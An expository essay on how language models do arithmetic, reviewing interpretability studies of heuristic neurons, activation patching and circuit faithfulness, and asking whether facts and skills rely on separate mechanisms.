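# Memorised lookup and procedural skill in language models: what bag-of-heuristics findings say about the line between facts and skills

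## What would it mean for a model to look up an answer or to work it out?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", it should continue with "Paris", and given "226 + 68 =", with "294". People tend to see the first answer as recall of a fact, an association specific to its subject that the model couldn't derive from anything else it knows. They tend to see the second as use of a skill, an ability to answer a whole family of inputs correctly, including ones that never appeared in training. Much of the work on correcting models or removing knowledge from them assumes that facts and skills rely on separate mechanisms.

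Studies of arithmetic have cast doubt on that assumption. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside several models for either a stored list of sums or a step-by-step procedure. They found many small memorised rules that together produce the answer, which they called a bag of heuristics. Each heuristic responds to a partial pattern in the input and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the weights adjusted during training), and from answers given in a single step, without written working. It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to larger models that reason at length.

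### From text to answer

The models discussed here are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a number. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it receives 226 as one input rather than as the separate digits 2, 2 and 6.

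The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now standard picture of this process. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far, with no processing of its own, so talk of "votes" that "add up" is close to literal.

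Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, so at the "=" sign in "226 + 68 =", a head can bring in information about 226. The MLP then works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Each pass through the layers yields one token, so a model that answers a sum with a single token has to finish the whole calculation in one pass.

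The MLP layers hold most of a typical transformer's weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an influential account of what they do. Each unit, or MLP neuron, has a key vector *k*, which determines the pattern that switches the neuron on, and a value vector *v*, which the neuron then writes into the residual stream. Leaving out a constant term, the output of the layer for an input vector *x* is

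*y* = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where the product *x* · *k*ᵢ measures how well the input matches the key of neuron *i*, and *f* is a function that, in the simplest version, sets negative matches to zero. To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training snippets that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes"; in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The value vectors were harder to read. Even in the upper layers, a value's favourite token matched the actual next token of the neuron's strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, though chance would give 0.0004%.

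The experiment supports describing MLP layers as key-value memories, but it doesn't establish that they are where a model keeps its facts. "Key-value memory" describes the form of the computation, and that form could serve a skill as well as a store of facts. A key can respond to a pattern as broad as "ends with a time range", which covers many sentences that were not in the model's training data. A single neuron usually doesn't determine a layer's prediction, either. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it.

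### Finding the parts that matter

Activation patching is one of a few standard interventions researchers use to find which components of a model produce an answer. They replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the output of one MLP layer, and inserting that output while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the layer carries information about the landmark. The shift doesn't show whether the layer also carries information about the language of the sentence or the need for a location, because both prompts share those features.

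In ablation, the researcher switches a component off, or fixes it at its average activity, and observes what is lost. For example, one might silence a single neuron and check whether the model still completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Ablation disturbs everything the component was carrying, which patching between two similar prompts mostly avoids. Both methods can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

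A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by means of one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, so researchers grade them by faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left working:

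faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is a measure of success, such as the score of the correct answer, and "nothing" means the model with every component fixed at its average. If the full model scores 1.0, the averaged model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.92, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or 90%. High faithfulness shows that the circuit is enough for the task, but the rest of the model might also be able to do it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated.

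### A table and a procedure

Lookup means producing an answer by matching the input to a stored pattern and reading out what is stored with it. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of reusable steps that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. Addition, for example, can be done either way.

A pure lookup table for adding two whole numbers, zero included, with a sum of at most 999 needs one entry per pair. If 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count separately, one pair sums to 0, two sum to 1, and so on up to 1,000 pairs that sum to 999, which makes 500,500 entries. The entries are independent, so a table that lacks 268 + 174 gives no answer to it, even if it contains 268 + 173.

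Column addition needs a 10-by-10 table of digit sums and one rule: add the digits in each column along with any carry, write the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. For 268 + 174, the units give 8 + 4 = 12 (write 2, carry 1), the tens give 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 (write 4, carry 1), and the hundreds give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 442. The same hundred entries and rule cover all 500,500 sums, and longer numbers too.

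The procedure, then, contains a table, but it differs from pure lookup in how many problems each stored entry serves. Corrupting one entry of the big table makes one sum wrong, while corrupting the digit sum 7 + 8 makes 4,950 of the 500,500 sums wrong in the units column alone. Many cases fall between these extremes. For example, the rule that two even numbers have an even sum applies to about a quarter of the pairs, and it rules out half the possible answers without determining which of the rest is correct.

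In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They could not fully explain it, which led them to ask what an explanation could look like. They suggest that in pure memorisation, past examples help with new ones only by showing which answers are common. Knowing LeBron James's basketball team, for example, does not tell anyone Donovan Mitchell's. In generalisation, past examples reveal rules that also apply to new ones. They also describe an intermediate case, "memorisation with rules of thumb", which they illustrate with English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. Many factual questions probably belong in this middle category, since a name can hint at a person's origins and therefore, weakly, at their sport.

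The Google DeepMind team also points out that any neuron can be described as a lookup table on a finite list of inputs. Recording how strongly the neuron responds to each input produces a table that describes it exactly on that list, even if the model generalises perfectly. Calling a neuron a lookup table is therefore almost uninformative unless we also know how it behaves on inputs outside the list and whether a shorter description, such as "responds to even numbers", fits it equally well.

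### Where the distinction comes from

The division between facts and skills is older than language models. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is more than applying known truths. Psychologists later separated declarative memory, for facts and events, from procedural memory, for skills, relying heavily on amnesic patients who improved at tasks but did not retain new facts. The distinction is still contested for humans. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that these patients kept only part of what skill involves, because a skilled person must also know which action to choose. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, apply the declarative–procedural distinction directly to transformers. They note that the analogy is attractive because MLP layers seem to store associations,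 while attention seems to route information and carry out procedures.

The analogy also appeals to people who modify models. Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer to a chosen question and its paraphrases, while unlearning changes them so that it loses a body of knowledge or an ability. If facts are stored separately, an editor can correct an outdated one without retraining the model, and an unlearning researcher can delete hazardous information without affecting general reasoning. But the borrowed categories fit less neatly than they seem to. In the psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R theory, which *SoK* (2026), a review of skills in AI agents, uses as its template, procedural memory consists of rules that pair a condition with an action. An MLP neuron, which detects a pattern and then writes a vector, fits that description about as well as it fits the description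 of a memory.

### Four tests

A better approach is to ask how a mechanism behaves. The two ideal ways of adding give opposite results on four tests:

| Test | Full table of sums | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mechanism cover unseen inputs? | No; a missing pair has no answer | Yes, for numbers of any length |
| Are its parts reused across inputs? | No; each entry serves one sum | Yes; 100 digit sums serve every problem |
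| Does damage spread to related inputs? | No; one lost entry costs one sum | Yes; one lost digit sum costs thousands |
| Does an edit stay local? | Yes | No; a changed digit sum alters thousands of answers |

Coverage is easy to measure only when the researcher controls the training data. Peng and colleagues trained a small transformer to trace paths through graphs and tested it on 10,000 graphs held out of training, so memorised answers could not help. With a model trained on a large part of the internet, nobody can be sure which sums the data included, so a correct answer to a small sum is weak evidence of skill.

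Reuse is hard to judge from circuits' connections alone, because two circuits can be connected differently and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had visibly different connections, yet they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same analysis can also detect a real difference, since it distinguished copying from memorised lookup in small models trained to do both. A convincing test of reuse therefore checks whether the parts found on some inputs also work on others.

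When researchers damage part of a model, it is informative to compare the effects on related and unrelated inputs. If silencing a neuron makes the model get 226 − 68 wrong, they can test whether it also gets 228 − 70 wrong, which has the same answer, or 226 − 31, which shares a number. Even a clear pattern must be interpreted carefully, because a component may matter by giving access to something stored elsewhere.

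Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the target answer changed, whether the change holds under rewording, and whether unrelated knowledge survived. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) write in *From Observation to Intervention* that no method can yet delete one association from a language model without changing related knowledge. This is evidence against the view that facts are stored as isolated entries, though the tools may also be too crude. A successful local edit is ambiguous too. If a calculator adds by columns, one can program an exception that makes it return 443 for 268 + 174 alone, but that would not show how the calculator had found 442 before.

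If a sharp boundary separates facts from skills, the four tests should agree. Naming capitals should behave like the table on all of them and addition like the column method, with few tasks in between. Removing some components should also damage a model's facts but not its skills, and removing others should do the reverse. If facts and skills lie on a continuum, stored patterns should vary by degrees in how many inputs they serve. A pattern for a capital city serves one input, a rule about sums in a certain range serves thousands, and a carry rule serves every sum. Damage should then fall off gradually as inputs become less alike, edits should affect other inputs that match the same patterns, and the tests may well disagree, for instance where a model handles most unseen sums but still gets some wrong.

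These predictions combine two separate claims, one about where a mechanism is located and one about how it works. Facts and skills might depend on different layers and both still work by matching patterns. An ablation that removed a model's facts and spared its arithmetic would be good evidence of separate locations, but it would not show whether the arithmetic used a carry rule or thousands of memorised patterns.

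## What is inside a language model when it does arithmetic?

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They did not train the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary training on text produces. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", with one of the four basic operators between two whole numbers from 0 to 300. The answer also had to be a single token, which ruled out negative results and any result above about 1,000 for the Llama models or about 520 for the other two. Division dropped the remainder, so the right answer to "45 ÷ 4 =" was 11.

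Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly. Pythia-6.9B answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. Its 75% on divisions is weak evidence that it can divide, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The detailed findings are about Llama3-8B. The main experiments gave similar results on the other three models, though removing neurons had a weaker effect in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J than in Llama3-70B.

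### How the numbers reach the "=" sign

To find the circuit, the researchers used activation patching. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one attention head or one MLP layer, at one token position, with its activity on a random other prompt such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the replacement moved the model from the right answer *r* (158) towards the other prompt's answer *r*′ (38):

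effect = ½ [ (*P**(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P**(*r*)) / *P**(*r*) ]

Here *P* is a probability before the replacement and *P** is the same probability after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 80% to 40%. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5. The researchers averaged this effect over 100 prompts for each operator, all of which the model had answered correctly.

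MLP layers mattered more than attention heads, only a few of which had a large effect. Three of these heads take part in all four operations. One copies the first number to the position of the "=" sign, another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number there. When the researchers blocked the earlier exchange of information between tokens, the circuit worked just as well. So each head delivers information about a single token, and information about the two numbers is first brought together at the "=" sign. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20.

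The first MLP layer detects properties of each number before the attention heads copy it. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The layer therefore marks 68 as ending in 8, even though 68 reaches the model as a single token.

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to find where the answer first appears. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information, in this case the answer, from the model's vector at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of Llama3-8B's 32 layers onwards. In Llama3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer became readable at about layer 39. From that point on, the circuit contains little besides MLP layers, so the researchers inferred that these layers write the answer. The inference is reasonable, but these probes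 can detect only information that a weighted sum of the vector's entries reveals, so earlier layers might hold a rough version of the answer in a form the probes can't detect.

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Two facts limit what this number shows. First, the circuit at this stage leaves out only attention heads. It includes every MLP layer in full, and therefore most of the model's weights. Second, faithfulness is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it measures how close the correct answer comes to the top rather than how often the circuit gets the problem right. If the correct answer, 158, had a logit of 19 and a wrong answer had a logit of 20, faithfulness would be 0.95 even though the circuit had got the sum wrong.

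### Down to single neurons

When the researchers patched the MLP neurons one at a time, very few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when, for each operator, they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, and fixed the others at their average activation. Across the 16 middle and late layers, that is 3,200 neurons per operator.

There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, and Llama3-8B gets 97% of them right, which is about 27 correct sums for each of the 3,200 neurons. This is evidence against a lookup table with one neuron per sum. Unless the neurons store sums in some scrambled joint code, each neuron must contribute to many different answers.

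Different operators depend on partly different neurons. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, and they therefore treat each of the four operations as a separate circuit. That percentage seems too high, given the overlap they report. For an average pair of operators, the neurons important to both make up 54% of the neurons important to either. With 3,200 neurons per operator, this means that the two share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. The 45% seems to describe the part of the combined set that the two operators don't share. On this reading, the operators reuse many of the same neurons, and most neurons that matter for subtraction also matter for addition, although they may respond to different patterns in each.

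To find out what the neurons do, the researchers treated them as key-value memories, following Geva and colleagues. For the key, they recorded a neuron's activity on every pair of numbers and plotted it on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds only to the first number appears as a band parallel to an axis. For the value, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding step directly to the value vector to show which tokens the neuron promotes.

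Many neurons had patterns that a person could name. For instance, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The researchers call this neuron a direct heuristic because its activity depends on both numbers and it promotes suitable answers. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers, and its value vector often holds information for later layers instead of an answer. One neuron in layer 17 fires on additions when one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. Nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2, as that operand may, though the sum may well not.

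### Five kinds of rule

After looking through many of these grids, the researchers defined five types of heuristic. The table gives an example neuron for each.

| Type | What switches it on | Example | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Addition, result around 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | Multiplication by a multiple of 13 | 585, 936, 546 |
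| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Subtraction, result below 100 and ending in 5 | 15, 5, 015 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction of a number from itself | 0, 000, 006 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small unrelated set (division only) | Division with result 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

These rules vary widely in quality. The neuron for multiples of 13 follows a law of arithmetic, since multiplying a multiple of 13 by any whole number gives another multiple of 13, and the ten tokens it promotes most are all multiples of 13. The neuron for results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 follows no such law, and it also promotes 446, which seems out of place.

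An automated procedure then compared each neuron with each possible rule. If *k* of the prompts satisfy a rule such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", the procedure lists the *k* prompts on which the neuron is most active (for a direct heuristic, it first multiplies the activity by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer). If at least 60% of these prompts satisfy the rule, the neuron gets that rule as a label. One neuron can have several labels. With this procedure, Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator. They examined neurons from the remaining 9% by hand and found no identifiable pattern.

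The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a 60% overlap is much easier to reach for broad rules than for narrow ones. An unrelated neuron would overlap by about 1% with a rule that 1% of prompts satisfy, but by about 50% with "the first number is even", which half of all prompts satisfy. A mild preference for even numbers would then be enough for a neuron to get that label. There were also many rules to match against, including 83 versions of the remainder rule for each of the two operands and the result. The researchers set the threshold by checking a range of labels by eye, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement. To test whether the labels mean anything, one has to remove the neurons and see how the model's answers change.

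### Removing the rules

In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed one type of rule at a time. For each rule, they chose 100 prompts that satisfied it and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. They then set every neuron labelled with that rule to zero and tested the model again. They needed the second group for comparison because silencing any set of important neurons might make the model worse at arithmetic in general.

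On prompts that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts. The damage therefore spreads to related problems, which counts against the idea that the model stores each sum separately. But the model still got about seven in ten of the affected prompts right. The researchers suggest that some neurons fail to fire on prompts that satisfy their rule, so removing them makes no difference there, and that each prompt satisfies several rules, so when one is gone the others still push towards the right answer.

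The researchers next tested a prediction of the second explanation, that removing all the rules that apply to one prompt should do much more harm. For "226 − 68 =", the relevant rules include "the first number is even" and "the result lies between 150 and 180". The researchers silenced the neurons that best fitted these rules, up to a fixed number. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply to the prompt. Accuracy fell much further in all four models when they silenced the relevant neurons.

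This is the best evidence that the labels describe something real, since a researcher can use them to predict which neurons a particular sum depends on. It is weaker evidence that the rules do the whole calculation. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which rules applied, so for this prompt they removed neurons already known to promote numbers close to 158. Removing them was likely to make the model favour 158 less. The result is consistent with the heuristics working out the answer, but also with them mostly translating into tokens what earlier components have partly worked out.

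### Why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong

A mechanism made of partial rules should fail in characteristic ways, so the researchers also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly with 50 that it had got wrong. On average, the prompts with wrong answers satisfied the rules of more neurons, so a shortage of rules covering the difficult prompts did not explain the errors.

Nikankin and colleagues then added up how much the heuristic neurons contributed to the correct answer's logit, based on each neuron's activation and how strongly its value vector promoted that answer. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model answered correctly. They conclude that errors come mainly from heuristics that apply to the prompt but raise the correct answer's logit too little.

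I would treat this as a suggestion and not as an established explanation.

The difference was small and the sample had only 100 prompts. The comparison also leaves out support for competing answers. A model gives a wrong answer when a wrong number scores higher than the right one, and strong support for a nearby wrong number could cause that as easily as weak support for the right one. The extra rules on the failed prompts might contribute to the errors if some of them favour wrong numbers.

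### How the rules develop during training

A model might first memorise sums, or learn some other method, and acquire its bag of heuristics only later in training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model, known as checkpoints, from many stages of training. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest point at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study, to the final checkpoint at step 143,000.

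The rules accumulated gradually, and at each successive checkpoint a larger share of the final heuristic neurons already had their final label. Each earlier checkpoint also had some heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but they contributed less than the neurons it shared with the final checkpoint, which accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average.

The researchers repeated the removal experiment at each checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operator, to check whether the model relied on a different mechanism. Removing 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. If the model had been relying on another mechanism at step 23,000, it should still have answered correctly without its relevant heuristic neurons.

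The checkpoints from step 23,000 onwards show no sign of an earlier mechanism, but the first 16% of training remains unexamined, and a model could memorise many small sums in that time. Pythia-6.9B's public checkpoints made it a practical choice for this question, but even the finished model gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. Its history shows how a weak set of rules grows, and a model that reaches 97% on addition may have developed differently. The researchers speculate that models settle on simple strategies early and then reinforce them, so that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, but one weak model's history is limited evidence for this.

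### Would other methods find the same rules?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the heuristic types themselves, from patterns that people find easy to recognise. They label a neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 as "100 to 200", because that was the nearest interval on their list. Neurons with less familiar patterns get no label. If the model organises numbers in a way that nobody thought to look for, this method would split that organisation into familiar patterns.

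*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a later study that first appeared in January 2026, provides a partial check. It traces circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of Llama3-8B. One of its case studies uses all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers estimated how much a neuron contributed to the output on each problem, rather than plotting when it was active. They then measured how well that contribution separated, for example, sums ending in 7 from all other sums. On their scale, 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and 0 means perfect separation in the opposite direction.

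For every possible last digit of the sum, the researchers found at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or higher, or 0.1 or lower. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but with noisier patterns, and they suggest that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum instead of the digit itself. An automatic labelling system had described some neurons in both groups quite differently. It associated one neuron for sums ending in 7 with years in texts about US presidents, and one for sums in the sixties with Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s.

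The researchers credit Nikankin and colleagues with finding the same features first, and the two studies agree on last digits and approximate ranges. They agree less well on remainders. The 2026 study looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder on division by other numbers from 2 to 9, and found one for 2 and one for 5, both of which divide 10, and essentially nothing else. For 3, 7 and 9 the scores stayed close to chance. This suggests that some of the more unusual labels for addition may be products of the matching procedure. It doesn't refute the longer list of remainder rules, because some of those apply to the operands and some to other operations, such as the multiplication neuron for 13. Since the two models are so closely related, the agreement between the studies is stronger evidence about the methods than about language models in general.

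We also can't tell from the original study whether the bag of heuristics reflects how transformers learn arithmetic or how these particular models split numbers into tokens. All four models can represent a number of several digits as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that receives 268 as a single token has to recover them first. Neurons in the first MLP layer show that Llama3-8B can recover at least some of this information, so its tokens make column addition less convenient but not impossible.

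Researchers also disagree about whether individual neurons are the right things to label. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restates the usual view that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, depending on the context. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for this view and that neurons are a network's natural building blocks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B classed about 90% of neurons as having one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. The article also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

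A neuron can follow a single rule whenever the model adds, even if it responds to presidents in other texts, and for arithmetic that would be enough. It would be a problem if the neuron made two unrelated contributions at the same moment. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example of a neuron with several uses promotes the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, and a heuristic neuron could work in the same way.

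### Memorised rules and memorised sums

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", but they also describe each neuron as a "memorized heuristic". These statements are consistent if the model has memorised rules that apply to many sums rather than the sums themselves. Each neuron performs lookup, but together the neurons cover a large family of inputs, as a skill does. If this is correct, lookup and skill are not alternatives, and finding one in a model is not evidence that the other is absent.

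Calling the rules "memorized" still goes beyond what the experiments show. The study did not compare sums that appeared in the training data with sums that did not, so it did not directly measure how far the rules extend beyond what the model had seen. The description is based on the form of the neurons, each of which pairs a pattern with a set of tokens. By that standard, the hundred single-digit sums used in column addition also count as memorised.

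The difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm, then, must lie in how the parts work together. Llama3-8B's errors show that its method doesn't guarantee the right answer, but the evidence that its rules are unordered is less complete. Indirect heuristics pass information to later layers, which is a kind of sequence. A neuron that fires when a result lies between 150 and 180 must also receive some signal about the result's size before the model selects the token 158. The study doesn't explain where that signal comes from. Rival accounts of arithmetic, which describe numbers as points on a helix or trace separate circuits for each digit, start from this question.

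## How do partial matches add up to an exact answer, and are facts recalled the same way?

The model adds up the scores from all its heuristics, so several broad ones can together produce one exact number, even though no heuristic mentioned so far singles out the answer to 226 − 68. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 matches 31 possible answers, and a rule for results that end in 8 matches 100 of the numbers below 1,000.

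### Adding scores instead of eliminating candidates

Suppose that three rules fire on "226 − 68 =", and that each adds 2 to the logit of every number that fits it. The scores and rules are invented for illustration, except for the range from 150 to 180. That range contains 31 whole numbers. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 also fit a rule for results ending in 8, and only 158 fits the third rule, a range from 140 to 163.

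| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | From 140 to 163 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 159 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 175 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 158 fits every rule, so it has the highest total. Adding the scores and taking the highest gives the same answer as finding the number common to all three sets, so the model doesn't have to eliminate the other numbers separately. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and −1.5 for 7. It is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither circuit detects them.

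When the rules' contributions are added, rather than used to intersect sets, a wrong answer that matches some of the rules can score close to the right one. To get probabilities, the model raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens. If the only possible answers are the numbers from 0 to 999, a total of 6 gives 158 a probability of about 13%, because 16 other numbers have a total of 4 and many more have totals above zero. If each rule adds 5 instead of 2, the probability rises to about 90%, even though the rules are no more precise. Many neurons with similar rules would have the same effect, which fits the observation by Nikankin and colleagues that each heuristic raises the right answer's logit only slightly.

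A weak vote makes a near miss more likely. Suppose the rule for results ending in 8 adds only 0.5. The total for 158 is now 4.5, while 159 still has 4, so any other neuron that adds 0.6 to 159 alone makes the model answer 159. If the rule for the range from 140 to 163 is weak instead, the closest rivals are 168 and 178, and the model is more likely to be wrong by exactly 10 or 20. Real range neurons could easily change the answer in this way because they don't support their whole range equally, as with the one for sums from about 240 to 270.

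If a model looked up each problem separately, we would have no reason to expect its answer to have the right size or last digit when an entry was missing. Near misses are therefore evidence against a plain table. They don't show that the model uses a bag of heuristics, though, because a step-by-step procedure can also produce them, as when someone subtracts in columns, forgets to borrow, and is off by exactly 10.

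### Half a million problems and 3,200 neurons

There are 500,500 ways to subtract one whole number below 1,000 from another without going below zero. That is about 156 problems for each of the 3,200 middle- and late-layer neurons that matter most for subtraction in Llama3-8B.

The comparison is rough. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers up to 300, which allow 45,451 such subtractions, or about 14 per neuron. The count of 3,200 neurons also leaves out the rest of the circuit.

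The 3,200 neurons could also, in principle, store the answers to all 500,500 problems, with each answer spread over many neurons rather than kept in one. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has about 12,000 weights, so 3,200 of them have about 39 million, and writing down all the answers takes about 5 million bits.

Even so, the comparison rules out a table with one neuron per problem. Most of the neurons have recognisable patterns, and silencing the neurons for one rule mainly harms performance on problems that fit it. Both findings are evidence against a scrambled table, which could work without either property. The rule for results from 150 to 180 applies to 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions, and a small number of neurons is enough because problems share rules in this way.

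### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how a few such rules fit together on a single problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in for its MLP layers made up of 30 million features, which are artificial units that ideally each respond to one recognisable pattern. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model completed "36+59=" with 95.

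Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. They call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, because they translate a property of the inputs into a property of the answer.

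The paths then combine much as the rules do in the invented example. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be within about 5 of the answer. If the estimate is 92, the answer must be 95 rather than 85 or 105. The estimate also accounts for the carry. The tens digits alone would give 80, but 36 plus something near 60 puts the answer in the nineties.

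It may seem wasteful to have a feature for each pair of final digits, when a single feature could respond to every sum with a given result. A simple neuron can't do this in one step, however. Suppose that it receives one signal from each number, *p*(*a*) and *q*(*b*), and fires when their sum is positive. For any choice of *p* and *q*,

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

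If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the neuron also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs a step between reading the two numbers and detecting a property of their sum, and the lookup features provide it. The constraint is looser for Llama3-8B, whose neurons multiply two such sums, so it doesn't fully explain how that model's range neurons get their information.

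Anthropic's researchers tested their account by intervening in the model as it added 36 and 59. When they reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path stopped working, but the estimate of the size remained mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, getting the tens digit right and the last digit wrong. Reversing the features for the approximate sizes of the numbers did not affect the last-digit path, so the two paths are largely separate. The wrong last digits did not follow a consistent pattern, however. The researchers point out that 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had counted twice. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have produced a number ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

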